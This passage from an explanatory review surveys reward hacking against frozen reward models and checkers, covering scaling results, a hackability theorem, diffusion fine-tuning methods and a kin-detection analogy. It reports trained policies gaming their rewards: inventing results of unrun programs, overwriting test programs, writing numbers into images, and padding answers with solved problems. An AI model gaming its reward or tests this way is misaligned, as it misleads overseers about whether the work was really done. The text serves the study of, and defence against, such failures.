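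Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and asked how much extra training data for the proxy helps. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold reward each one reached. This peak grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. With the smallest proxies, plain log M fitted almost equally well, but growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse.

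This growth is very slow. Going from 600 comparisons to 360,000 raises √(log M) by only 41 percent. Aouad and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model in which each response's true reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution. The best of n such draws grows like √(2 log n), and log n is close to the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling, which explains why the gold reward at first rises with √KL. But the policy can only benefit from differences between responses that the comparisons have revealed, so the useful amount of KL divergence grows only with log M. They tested this by selecting or reweighting sampled responses, not by training a policy.

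A frozen pretrained network such as CLIP gets no new comparisons. If the same reasoning applies to it, the most a policy can gain from its score is fixed before the policy starts training, and extra optimisation can only reach that point or overshoot it.

### A theorem about safe proxies

The experiments leave open whether a better-designed proxy could avoid the problem entirely. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied this mathematically. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

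J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Here J is a policy's average total reward. In words, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives 1 point for cleaning the attic alone and 0 for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, although the owner would prefer the second. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either always or never cleans a given room. A higher proxy score then means at least 1 more point from those two rooms, and neglecting the kitchen loses at most 1 point, so the owner never prefers the option with the lower proxy score.

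This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, which earns 1 point from the proxy and 1 from the owner. Another always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the attic nine times out of ten, which earns an average of 0.9 from the proxy and 1.9 from the owner. The first policy scores higher on the proxy even though it is worse for the owner.

The theorem generalises this. When the set of possible policies includes all random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. This is because a policy's total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so each reward function has one direction of change in these frequencies that increases it fastest. If the directions for the proxy and the true reward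 differ, some small change in the frequencies raises one reward and lowers the other, and a policy that acts at random can make that change. The problem remains even if we consider only policies that do almost as well as possible on the proxy.

The theorem does not show that training will move from the better policy to the worse one, or that the loss would be large enough to matter. It applies equally to a reward model with one trivial error and to a useless one, so it can't be used to choose between them. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative and leave open whether a hackable proxy might be safe with limited optimisation. They also prove that any finite set of policies allows at least one unhackable pair of rewards that are neither constant nor equivalent. The theorem's practical value is to show that if a frozen reward model ranks even one pair of policies differently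 from its designers, no proof can guarantee that raising its score is always an improvement.

### Errors within a policy's reach

Most possible false positives never affect training. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied which ones do by deliberately adding errors to a program that checks sums with decimal numbers. The unaltered program checked answers correctly, so they could use it to measure the true success rate throughout training.

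Some of the errors were random. The checker flipped its verdict with a fixed probability, regardless of the response. At moderate levels, these errors slowed learning but hardly changed the final result, because a policy can't learn to trigger random errors. Other errors depended on the content of the response. One version of the checker accepted every response that contained the word "Certainly", and another accepted every response that contained "python".

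Gupta and Joshi report that a policy trained with the correct checker had a final success rate of 85.6 percent on the problems. The rate was 64.3 percent with the "Certainly" error and 0.6 percent with the "python" error.

The two words did such different amounts of harm because of the text that tends to come with them. After "Certainly", the policy worked through the sum as usual and mostly got it right. Learning stalled because nearly every response now earned the reward, which left the algorithm almost no differences in reward to learn from. To use "python", the policy wrote a short program and made up the result without running it. Training therefore reinforced a way of answering that was almost always wrong.

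The checker's error rate before training did not predict these outcomes. "Total collapse" was possible even when false positives were very rare at the start. In another comparison, a checker that accepted numbers within an equal margin on either side of the right answer led only to a plateau. A checker with an uneven margin caused a collapse, even though it accepted fewer wrong answers. A likely reason is that the safest number to aim for is the middle of the accepted range, which is the right answer only when the margin is even.

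According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the loss of accuracy in these experiments tracked how often the policy produced the trigger before training, multiplied by how far above average the responses containing it scored. This product is close to the exposure measure that Lyu and colleagues used to predict which flaw in a judge a policy would exploit.

The second quantity explains why a false positive must also be rewarded reliably. When the checker accepted the trigger only half the time, the policy did not learn to exploit it. An algorithm that compares responses with their group average reinforces a trick only if it gets more reward than the alternatives. Once honest attempts succeed 60 percent of the time, a trick that works 50 percent of the time gets below-average reward, and training makes it rarer.

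Errors in language-model judges seem to follow a similar pattern, although the evidence is thinner. In an experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, researchers gave judges eight artificial biases. Policies learned to exploit only six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps. Biases less related to the task took longer to find. In the collapses onto empty answers described earlier, the policy needed no help to reach the error, since an empty answer is one of the easiest outputs to produce.

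This gives some reason for optimism about frozen reward models. A network such as CLIP must have an enormous number of false positives among all possible images, but a robot can produce only those that its body, surroundings and camera allow, while an image generator can produce far more. The same frozen model could therefore be a safe enough reward for one policy and a poor one for another.

### Does training create hacks or inherit them?

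Researchers disagree about how much of this behaviour comes from training. On one view, a policy inherits its hacks from the starting model, and training merely keeps them. On the other, training amplifies them, sometimes from a tiny beginning. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, set out the two positions and propose a way to reconcile them. (This is a different Li from the one who studied the empty answers.)

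The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty supports the first view if the reward is only pass or fail. A false positive and a correct answer both score 1, so the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. If the starting model produced one accepted wrong answer for every ten right ones, the best policy does too. Training filters out rejected answers without changing the proportions of the accepted ones.

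This argument doesn't apply to most frozen reward models, because they return graded scores. A cosine similarity or toxicity score can be higher for a false positive than for an honest output, as in the worked example that ended at 69 percent, and the formula then predicts amplification. Much of the evidence in the dispute concerns programs that check answers, which usually return only pass or fail, so it may understate the risk from graded scores.

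The experimental evidence is mixed even for those programs. In Zhang's study of programming tasks, some wrong programs passed the tests. Li and colleagues describe the trained model's wrong programs as ones that the starting model already wrote. Gupta and Joshi add that the share of such programs did not grow over 800 training steps and accuracy on separate tests hardly changed.

A study by Khalifa and colleagues provides contrary evidence. Its models could overwrite the program that tested them. Before reinforcement learning, six models learned from example solutions, only 1.2 percent of which contained a hack. According to Gupta and Joshi, two of the six were hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true success rate then collapsed. Without the examples, two of eight models learned to hack. A model evidently doesn't need to start with hacks to learn them, and most of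 the models that had seen hacks did not go on to hack much.

Li and colleagues suspect that the important difference is the number of prompts on which the same wrong answer earns a reward. A policy uses the same weights for every prompt, so when training rewards an answer on one prompt, that answer becomes somewhat more likely on others too. Training then reinforces the answer further if it also earns a reward on those prompts, and makes it less likely if it doesn't.

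One experiment tested this on a very small language model, with about 100,000 parameters, that multiplied single digits. There were only 64 problems and 100 possible answers, so the probability of every answer could be calculated exactly instead of sampled. The checker accepted one wrong answer on every problem. In one condition this wrong answer was different for each problem, and in another it was the same for all 64. The checker's error rate was identical in both conditions.

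Before training, about 13 percent of the accepted answers were wrong. After training, this fell to 2.5 percent when every problem had a different wrong answer. When all the problems shared one wrong answer, the average was 16 percent, but the ten runs ranged from 2 to 56 percent, so the average by itself is weak evidence of amplification. Training with larger steps gave clearer evidence. The shared wrong answer rose by 60 percentage points and became more common in all ten runs, while the separate wrong answers still became rarer.

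Li and colleagues confirmed the mechanism by giving each problem its own copy of the network, so that nothing learned on one problem could affect another. Then the number of problems sharing the wrong answer no longer mattered.

A strong KL penalty did not help in this experiment. When each problem had a different wrong answer, the penalty preserved the starting model's mix of right and wrong answers, as the formula predicts. True accuracy fell from 98 to 82 percent because the penalty stopped training from removing errors.

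The study also compared two ways of repairing a checker. One removed a wrong answer that all the problems shared, and the other removed the same number of errors that the problems did not share. Counting errors would rate the two repairs as equal, but removing the shared answer led to higher true accuracy after training, by 8 percentage points with small training steps and by 38 with larger ones.

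The explanation is untested on full-sized language models. In the experiment, a shared error is the same two digits across problems, and Li and colleagues put the wrong answers into the starting model themselves. Zhang's tests had different flaws for different tasks, while overwriting the test program works on any task, so the two studies fit the pattern. But nobody has measured how widely the errors in either study were shared across tasks.

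If the pattern holds more generally, it is a problem for rewards from frozen image models, because their errors often affect a whole type of situation. For example, Robometer gave high scores for opening a drawer whether or not the instruction specified that drawer. A policy that learns many tasks from such a model would meet the same false positive in each task, and few tasks would discourage the behaviour it rewards.

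## Does access to the reward model's gradient speed up reward hacking?

The training methods described so far use only the reward model's scores. An engineer who has the model's weights can also compute its reward gradient, the derivative of the score with respect to the policy's output. For a picture, the reward gradient shows how the score would change if each pixel were made slightly brighter or darker. Attackers use the same calculation to build adversarial examples, pictures altered too faintly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier name the wrong object. So a policy trained on reward gradients might find a reward model's errors very quickly.

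Reward gradients make training much faster, so a policy reaches any given error sooner. It is less clear that they make the hacking worse, meaning that the outputs are worse at the same level of proxy reward.

### Two estimates of the same slope

Consider a policy that outputs a list x of n numbers. It has an adjustable average for each number, together written θ, and adds noise drawn from a standard normal distribution. Training needs to know how the expected reward changes with θ. From one output, it can estimate this in two ways:

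policy gradient: r(x) · (x − θ)

reward gradient: ∇r(x)

The policy gradient uses only the score, and moves the averages towards outputs that scored well. The reward gradient is the slope of the scorer. For any reasonably smooth reward, both estimates are right on average, but one can be far noisier than the other.

A linear reward shows by how much. Let r(x) = w · x, where w has length 1, and start with θ at zero, so that x is standard normal. The reward gradient is then w for every output, with no error at all. The policy gradient is (w · x) x. If the axes are chosen so that w points along the first one, its entries are

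x₁², x₁x₂, x₁x₃, …, x₁xₙ

Their averages are 1, 0, 0, …, 0, which is w, as it should be. The variance of the first entry is E[x₁⁴] − 1 = 3 − 1 = 2, and the variance of each of the others is 1, so the total variance is 2 + (n − 1) = n + 1.

Averaging over N outputs divides the mean squared error by N, so making the typical error as small as the gradient itself takes n + 1 outputs. A colour picture 512 pixels square has 786,432 numbers, so even after averaging over 256 such pictures, the error would be about 55 times as long as the gradient. This overstates the disadvantage of not having the gradient, because real image generators have far fewer independent ways of varying their pictures, but it explains why the reward gradient is attractive.

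In the same example, suppose the true reward is v · x, where v has length 1 and cosine ρ with w. A step of size η along either estimate raises, on average, the proxy reward by η and the true reward by ρη. As a first answer, then, the expected true reward at any given proxy reward is the same with either estimate, and training with the reward gradient only reaches that proxy reward sooner.

Holding the KL divergence equal gives a different comparison. In this example the divergence is half the squared distance that θ has moved. A step along the reward gradient costs η²/2, while a step along the policy gradient costs

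(η²/2) · [1 + (n + 1)/N]

because the noise also moves θ in useless directions. With n = 1,000 and N = 100, the policy gradient uses up 11 times as much divergence for the same gain. At equal divergence, the reward gradient has raised the proxy about 3.3 times as far, which is good if the proxy still tracks the true reward and bad if it has stopped doing so. A claim that gradient access makes hacking worse should therefore specify what the comparison held equal.

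Real scorers aren't linear, so the noise may affect which errors a policy finds. A faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels hardly changes the score of any sampled picture, so the policy gradient would need an enormous number of samples to detect it. The reward gradient can reveal it from one picture. Lyu and colleagues' exposure measure, described earlier, also depends on how often the policy already produces a bad output, but a reward gradient can lead towards a false positive that the policy has never produced. This is the best theoretical reason to expect access to the reward gradient to make hacking worse and not just faster.

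### Drawing a picture as a series of actions

Most experiments on this question use image generators. A derivative with respect to the output makes more sense for images than for text, because a pixel can change by a small amount but a word can't.

The generators are diffusion models, networks trained to remove noise from pictures. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and removes a little of it at each of, for example, 50 steps. At step t, the network takes the prompt c and the noisy picture xₜ and computes an average μ for the next picture. The program then adds a small amount of fresh noise ε:

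xₜ₋₁ = μ(xₜ, c, t) + σₜ · ε

where σₜ sets how much noise to add. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, treat each of these steps as an action. The policy is the denoising network, the situation is the prompt together with the current noisy picture, and the action is the choice of the next picture. The probability of a finished picture is too hard to compute, but each step follows a normal distribution, so its log-probability is exact:

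log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) = −‖xₜ₋₁ − μ(xₜ, c, t)‖² / (2σₜ²) + constant

Their method, denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), repeats four steps:

1. The generator makes 256 pictures, and the program stores every intermediate stage.
2. The scorer rates the finished pictures. The intermediate stages earn nothing.
3. The program subtracts the running average reward for the prompt and divides by its standard deviation.
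4. If the result is positive, the algorithm shifts μ at every stage towards the noise that the program happened to add. If it is negative, the algorithm shifts μ away from it.

DDPO needs only a number for each finished picture, so almost anything can supply the reward. One of the rewards was the size of the picture's compressed file. Another was the LAION aesthetics predictor, a simple model that uses a picture's CLIP embedding to predict how people would rate it from 1 to 10. The predictor was trained on 176,000 human ratings, in which the top scores went mostly to artworks. Training with this reward changed the generator's output from natural-looking pictures to artistic drawings.

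Black and colleagues used two frozen models to reward pictures for matching their prompts. LLaVA, a vision-language model, described each picture, and a language model measured how much of the prompt the description covered. Before training, the generator never correctly depicted some prompts, such as "a dolphin riding a bike". Training on such a prompt alone would probably have produced no successes to reinforce, but the generator learned this one because it trained on easier prompts at the same time. The animals also became more like cartoons, although cartoons weren't in the prompts. Black and colleagues suggest that this happened because pictures of animals doing human activities are usually cartoons, or because LLaVA recognises cartoons more easily.

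### Working backwards from the score

If the scorer is a neural network, the whole calculation from the initial noise to the final score is differentiable. Backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, can then find how each of the generator's weights affected the score. The scorer's weights stay frozen.

ReFL was the first method to fine-tune a diffusion model using the reward model's gradient. It stops denoising at a random late step, predicts the clean image in one step, scores that prediction and backpropagates through that single step. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) presents DRaFT, which completes all 50 denoising steps and scores the actual final image. DRaFT can backpropagate through all of the steps or only the last K.

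In *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) estimate that the whole sequence needs about a terabyte of memory for a single picture. Their method, AlignProp, halves this with LoRA, which leaves the generator's original weights alone and trains a small set of added weights. It then recomputes most intermediate results as needed instead of storing them, which reduces the memory to about 15 gigabytes.

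Clark and colleagues found that backpropagating through more steps did not always improve results. The gradients grew explosively as K rose, and beyond 30 steps they were almost at right angles to the gradient from the last step alone. They compared the versions on Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2), a CLIP model adapted to predict which of two generated pictures people prefer. The untrained generator scored 0.270. Training raised the score to 0.303 when backpropagating through all 50 steps, and to 0.347 when backpropagating through only the last. A variant called DRaFT-LV scored highest, at 0.354. It adds fresh noise to the finished picture twice, denoises it each time, and sums the gradients.

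When AlignProp backpropagated through all the steps, the generator collapsed within two passes through the training prompts, producing the same picture for every prompt. Prabhudesai and colleagues fixed this by choosing the number of steps, K, at random from 0 to 50 each time. A fixed K of 10 gave a higher HPSv2 reward than a K of 1, and the random choice gave a higher reward than either. Clark and colleagues found K = 1 slightly better than K = 10, but their training settings were different, so the best K probably depends on the settings.

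| Method | What it takes from the scorer | Backpropagation through denoising | Reported failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO | Score only | None | Noise; numbers written into pictures |
| ReFL | Gradient | One jump from a random late stage | Very similar pictures |
| DRaFT | Gradient | All 50 steps, or the last K | Very similar pictures |
| AlignProp | Gradient | A random number of steps, up to 50 | One picture for every prompt, when K was always 50 |

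Clark and colleagues report that DRaFT raised aesthetic scores more than 200 times faster than DDPO, and that DRaFT-LV learned about twice as fast as ReFL. Prabhudesai and colleagues' method took 48 minutes to reach an HPSv2 score that DDPO took about 23 hours to reach on the same four processors.

The hacking also happened quickly. In Clark and colleagues' experiments on aesthetic scores, the pictures improved at first and then became nearly identical. When the reward was plain CLIP similarity to "a raccoon washing dishes", the similarity kept rising while the pictures got worse. With an object detector's score for strawberries in a bowl of fruit as the reward, the bowls filled with more and more strawberries.

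Clark and colleagues also used reward gradients to attack a frozen classifier on purpose, training the generator to draw a mouse, a dog or a bear that the classifier would label as a cat. The resulting animals kept their own shapes but had cat-like textures. Researchers already knew that such classifiers rely heavily on texture, and the generator learned to exploit that weakness by following the reward gradient.

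### Comparing policies at the same reward

These collapses don't show that reward gradients make hacking worse, because the collapsed policies had usually reached much higher scores than the policies trained without gradients. On animal prompts, for example, AlignProp raised the average aesthetic score from 5.73 to 8.94, while DDPO reached only 7.18 with the same amount of training. DDPO's pictures might look just as bad if its score also reached 8.94.

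Higher reward can also mean better pictures. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained generators on HPSv2 with AlignProp, which uses the reward gradient, and with DDPO, which doesn't, then asked people to compare the results. People thought AlignProp's pictures looked better in 82 percent of comparisons and matched the prompt better in 64 percent. At that stage of training, AlignProp was ahead on both the proxy reward and human judgements. But this comparison also held the amount of training equal, so it can't show whether AlignProp is a better method or just a faster one.

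In *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) come closer to a fair test. They train a generator on one reward model, evaluate it with another that it never trained on, and plot the second score against the first, which is the proxy reward. This lets readers compare methods at the same proxy reward, however long each took to get there. If the second score falls or rises only slowly as the first increases, the generator is probably exploiting the reward model it trained on.

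Zhang and colleagues compared AlignProp, DDPO and their own method, Temporal Diffusion Policy Optimization (TDPO), in three pairings of reward models. TDPO did best in all three, and it kept its advantage when the generators were tested on animals that had not appeared in training. They also describe reinforcement learning methods such as DDPO as less prone to over-optimisation than other approaches, but slower to learn.

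DDPO, which doesn't use the reward gradient, usually updates the generator twice for each batch of pictures. When Zhang and colleagues raised this to 100 updates, with a lower learning rate, DDPO learned faster but over-optimised more at the same proxy reward. Some of the harm that seems to come from reward gradients may therefore come from aggressive updates.

Fast learning doesn't have to cause this harm. TDPO also makes 100 updates per batch, and it learned faster than either version of DDPO while over-optimising less. It trains a small critic to predict the final score from each intermediate picture, and rewards each denoising step according to how far the actual final score exceeds this prediction. TDPO-R, which also periodically resets the critic's active neurons (those that respond to its inputs), over-optimised even less. Resetting the inactive neurons made over-optimisation worse.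 Zhang and colleagues suggest that the active neurons overfit to early training, while the inactive ones limit how closely the critic can fit an imperfect reward.

They also show example pictures from each method at nearly the same proxy reward, an aesthetic score between 6.9 and 7.1. Both methods had lost variety. AlignProp's pictures shared a painting style, while DDPO's looked like photographs with similar sunlight and grassy backgrounds, even when the prompt was "shark" or "fish". The examples all came from one random seed, so they can't establish which method lost more variety.

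The second reward model is an imperfect substitute for people's judgements. Two of the three pairings were between HPSv2 and PickScore, which are both adapted from the same version of CLIP and may share its errors. Two reward models' scores can also differ because the models reward different qualities. When Clark and colleagues trained a generator on PickScore, its HPSv2 score rose less than a quarter as much as when they trained it on HPSv2. They considered this fairly good transfer, but some of the missing gain could come from such differences and some from hacking.

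### Hacks found without a gradient

DDPO, which learns only from scores, also produced one of the best-known hacks of a frozen vision-language model. Black and colleagues trained the generator on prompts that asked for a certain number of animals, again using LLaVA's descriptions for the reward. The generator learned to write something like the number into the picture instead of drawing the right number of animals. In one example, the words "sixx ttutttas" appear above eight turtles.

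This is a typographic attack, in which writing in a picture overrides what the picture shows. Researchers had already found that CLIP could be fooled this way. The misspelling suggests that text only had to be close to "six turtles" to raise the score. The hack was probably also easy to find, because a generator trained on pictures from the internet already produces some with writing in them. Drawing exactly six turtles is much harder for it. The method that learned more slowly and had less access to the scorer still learned the hack.

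DDPO could also ruin pictures completely. When the reward was a large compressed file, the generator eventually produced unrecognisable noise. Noise really is hard to compress, so the score was accurate and the problem was the choice of reward. In a less extreme case, Black and colleagues trained on a preference model called ImageReward and tracked the aesthetic score as a check. For the prompt "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score began to fall within 25,000 scored pictures. They describe the over-optimisation as neither severe nor unreasonably fast.

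Language models can exploit a frozen scorer in the same way. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) reward a model for being confident in its own answers. Their measure, self-certainty, is how far the model's probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word) are from being equal, averaged over the response:

C(y) = (1/L) · Σᵢ KL(U ‖ pᵢ)

where L is the number of tokens in response y, pᵢ is the model's distribution for token i, and U gives every token the same probability.

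In one experiment, a frozen copy of the starting model computed the score, and the policy trained with GRPO, a policy gradient method. After about 100 updates, the policy began adding a second, already solved problem to its answers. Responses suddenly became much longer, and accuracy on test problems collapsed. An easy problem with a known solution is presumably very predictable text, so adding it raises the average certainty. This didn't happen when the current policy computed the score.

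### When the reward is the policy's own confidence

Zhao and colleagues also compared two ways of training on self-certainty when the policy scores itself. Using self-certainty directly as a loss, which means following its derivative, led to reward hacking and a collapse in performance. The policy gradient version trained reliably. At first sight, this is strong evidence that following the derivative makes reward hacking more likely.

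But the reward in this comparison wasn't a frozen external model, and that changes what the derivative does. When a score u depends on the policy's own weights, the slope of its average has two parts:

∇E[u(y)] = E[u(y) · ∇log π(y)] + E[∇u(y)]

The first part makes high-scoring responses more likely. The second raises the scores of responses without changing which ones the policy writes. For self-certainty, the policy can do this by becoming more confident about every token, whether the answer is right or wrong. A loss computed on responses the policy has already written uses the second part. GRPO treats the scores as fixed numbers, so it uses only the first.

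With a frozen scorer, the second part is zero, because changing the policy's weights doesn't change the score of a given output. The policy gradient and the reward gradient are then two estimates of the same slope, as in the linear example. In the self-certainty experiment, they were slopes in different directions. That result is a good reason not to let a policy adjust its own scorer through the reward gradient, but it is little evidence about reward gradients from a frozen network such as CLIP.

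### Following the gradient with restraints

The best policy under a KL penalty, derived earlier, doesn't depend on how training estimates the gradient. Reward gradient and policy gradient methods that reached this policy would therefore hack the reward equally. In practice, training stops before reaching it, and many of the fast methods have no KL penalty.

In *Adjoint Matching*, Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2025) use reward gradients to aim directly at this policy. They show that the noise added during training has to follow a particular schedule, or the generator will produce a different mix of pictures from the best policy's. They report that their generators did better than earlier methods on preference models not used in training and kept more variety. But as the earlier examples showed, even the exact best policy can hack the reward.

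Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) change the reward instead, in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*. They add words for a desirable quality to one copy of the prompt and words for an undesirable quality to another, score each picture against both, and train on the difference. Any feature that raises both scores equally cancels out. Rocamonde and colleagues used a baseline sentence in a similar way to remove the background from CLIP's reward. The two methods also have a similar limit, because an error that affects only one of the two scores doesn't cancel out.

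Clark and colleagues tried simpler restraints. They trained generators on HPSv2 and used PickScore to check for over-optimisation. The most effective restraint was to shrink the weights that training had added. If W is an original block of weights and A the trained addition, the generator uses

W + α · A

with α somewhere between 0 and 1. This worked better than a KL penalty or stopping training early, and an engineer can choose α after training, whereas each strength of KL penalty needs its own training run. Restoring variety was harder. Randomly switching off as much as 95 percent of the aesthetic scorer's units during training did not prevent the collapse to similar pictures. A bonus for differences between pictures did increase variety, but it lowered the aesthetic score and could make the pictures overly stylised.

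### What a brain can do without the derivative

A brain's learning system has no access to the gradient of an innate detector. If a circuit in a chick's brainstem responds to a red patch, its output may affect what the chick learns, but it doesn't indicate that a slightly longer patch would produce a stronger response. The chick has to come across a longer patch to learn that. In this respect, an innate detector is more like the scorer in DDPO than the one in DRaFT.

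But a learner can build a model that predicts the detector's response, as the Thought Assessors in Byrnes's theory do. The brain could in principle use this model to look for situations that would set off the detector, without experiencing each one. Neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain computes anything like a derivative to do this, but it could also imagine several possibilities and pick the one with the highest predicted response.

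Engineers already use a critic's derivative when the reward itself has no usable one. The kneeling robot's policy, for example, followed the derivative of its critic, not of CLIP. Clark and colleagues tried something similar for pictures. Their critic started as a copy of the reward model, and they trained small added weights so that it could predict the final score from intermediate stages. The generator learned faster with this critic than with backpropagation through all 50 steps, but more slowly than with the truncated versions. The critic predicted poorly from the early stages, which were the noisiest.

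Experiments on monkeys show that a model of a real neuron can be good enough for this. In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) recorded from neurons in V4, a middle stage of the visual cortex, while monkeys looked at pictures. They fitted an artificial network to predict each neuron's response, then used the network's derivative to change the pixels of an image until the predicted response was very high. When the monkeys saw these images, many of the targeted neurons fired more strongly than they had for any natural picture. The images worked as supernormal stimuli, and the researchers found them using a derivative they could not have obtained from the neurons themselves.

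*Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network* (Ponce, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) searched for images that strongly activate visual neurons, without using a model of those neurons. An image generator made a set of pictures, a monkey looked at them, and a program kept and recombined the ones that made a neuron in the inferior temporal cortex fire most. After many rounds, the pictures drove the neuron more strongly than natural images did. As with DDPO and the turtles, a search that used only scores found an extreme stimulus, given enough attempts.

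Neither experiment involved an innate reward circuit, and the researchers, not the monkeys, did the searching. The experiments still make it plausible that a brain with a good enough predictor could find the false positives of its own detectors. It would also run into the predictor's errors, because the predictor may predict a strong response to an imagined situation that the innate circuit never gives. The animal can learn from such an error and improve its predictor. A false positive of the circuit produces no prediction error to learn from, since the circuit responds as predicted, and each success makes the animal more likely to seek it out again.

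## Do several cues resist reward hacking better than one?

An animal that has learned to trigger one innate detector may still fail to trigger a second that responds to a different cue. Engineers hope for the same protection when they combine the scores of several reward models. The amount of protection depends on how they combine the scores and whether the same bad outputs score highly on every model.

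### How people recognise their siblings

People seem to use at least two cues to recognise their brothers and sisters. Relatedness affects whom it is advantageous to help and whom to avoid as a mate, but nobody can observe it directly. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007) propose in *The architecture of human kin detection* that the brain estimates it from cues. The better cue is seeing one's own mother care for a newborn, but only an older sibling can see this. A younger sibling has to rely on another cue, such as how long the two have lived together.

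Experimenters can't rearrange families to test this, so Lieberman and colleagues compared people whose families already differed. More than 600 people answered questions about their siblings. One group of 154, aged 16 to 21, reported how many favours they had done each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney. Others rated their disgust at the idea of sexual contact with a sibling, or judged how wrong incest between other people was. The researchers counted the maternal cue as present if the person had lived with the sibling from the sibling's birth and was certain that they shared a biological mother.

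When the maternal cue was absent, people who had lived with a sibling for longer were more generous towards that sibling and more averse to incest. When the cue was present, generosity and aversion were high regardless of how long they had lived together.

Older siblings provide a more direct comparison, because they can have both cues. Across 128 pairs, generosity towards the younger sibling had a correlation of 0.32 with the maternal cue and 0.24 with years together. But the two cues also had a correlation of 0.66 with each other, so part of each figure may really belong to the other cue. A partial correlation removes this overlap. For years together (Y), generosity (G) and the maternal cue (M), it is

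(r_YG − r_MG · r_YM) / √[(1 − r_MG²)(1 − r_YM²)]

which is (0.24 − 0.32 × 0.66) / 0.71, or 0.04. The same calculation leaves 0.22 for the maternal cue. So years together added almost nothing once the maternal cue was taken into account. However, only 16 percent of older siblings lacked the maternal cue, so the comparison depends on a small number of unusual families.

Lieberman and colleagues conclude that the brain uses the stronger cue when it is available and the weaker one when it is not, rather than simply adding the two up. They acknowledge that their data are correlational and that some unidentified cue, closely tied to these two, could be responsible.

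The cues can also produce false positives. Years of living together predicted generosity and sexual aversion even towards siblings people believed were adopted or stepsiblings. *Coresidence Duration and Cues of Maternal Investment Regulate Sibling Altruism Across Cultures* (Sznycer, De Smet and colleagues, 2016) describes similar evidence from Israeli kibbutzim, where unrelated children grew up together, and from Taiwanese families that adopted infant girls as future brides for their sons. Marriage or fertility records suggest that these children later felt little attraction to each other, although some researchers dispute this interpretation.

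Sznycer and colleagues repeated the generosity study with six samples from California, Hawaii, Dominica, Belgium and Argentina. In the first five samples, the effect of years together again depended on whether the maternal cue was present. This is encouraging, but the replication is not fully independent, because Lieberman is an author of both papers. The first Californian sample also has the same age range, mean age and standard deviation as the 2007 one, so it may include the same people. The evidence on incest is less consistent. *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* found that years living with a same-sex sibling affected disgust and moral judgement, but years with an opposite-sex sibling did not. Lieberman and colleagues had found the reverse for moral judgement. The later paper describes its data as too limited for further analysis.

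Not every available cue seems to count. Sznycer and colleagues found no effect on generosity from seeing one's father with a newborn. They had expected this cue to be weaker, because a man may unknowingly raise another man's child.

Kin detection is a poor model for preventing reward hacking, because either cue is enough by itself to identify a sibling. The second cue helps people recognise siblings whom the first would miss, but it doesn't correct the error when the first cue identifies a non-sibling as a sibling. Similarly, Belding's ground squirrels are less aggressive towards animals they grew up with, related or not, and females are also less aggressive towards sisters raised elsewhere, whom they probably recognise by smell. To protect against false positives, a reward system has to require that an output satisfy every detector.

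### What each way of combining scores rewards

Suppose two detectors each give an output a score from 0 to 1. The table compares four ways of combining the scores for three imaginary outputs.

| Output | Two scores | Mean | Minimum | Product | Both at least 0.6? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Bad, fools the first detector | 1.0, 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | No |
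| Bad, fools both detectors | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | Yes |

Averaging two detectors' scores lets a high score on one make up for a low score on the other. A policy can therefore concentrate on whichever detector is easier to exploit. Rubric scores that add up many criteria have the same weakness.

The minimum rewards only improvement in the lower score. This blocks the second output in the table, but it lets the stricter detector control training. If that detector wrongly gives a good output a low score, a high score from the other detector can't raise the reward.

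The product falls between the two. Its slope with respect to one score equals the other score, so when the scores are 1.0 and 0.5, a small gain on the second detector raises the product twice as much as the same gain on the first. A score near zero makes the product small, but a moderately low one may not, and in the table the product is slightly higher for the bad output than for the good one.

With a threshold on each score, the policy gets no extra reward for exceeding it, so training doesn't push the policy to exaggerate a feature that a detector already accepts. But pass-or-fail rewards make it more common for all the samples in a GRPO group to get the same reward, and those groups provide no learning signal.

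Stricter rules for combining detectors miss more successes. If two detectors each independently reject 20 percent of good outputs, requiring both to accept rejects 36 percent (1 − 0.8²). Requiring five such detectors to accept rejects 67 percent. This may be acceptable, since false positives usually harm training more than missed successes do, but a policy that rarely succeeds may then receive too few rewards to learn from.

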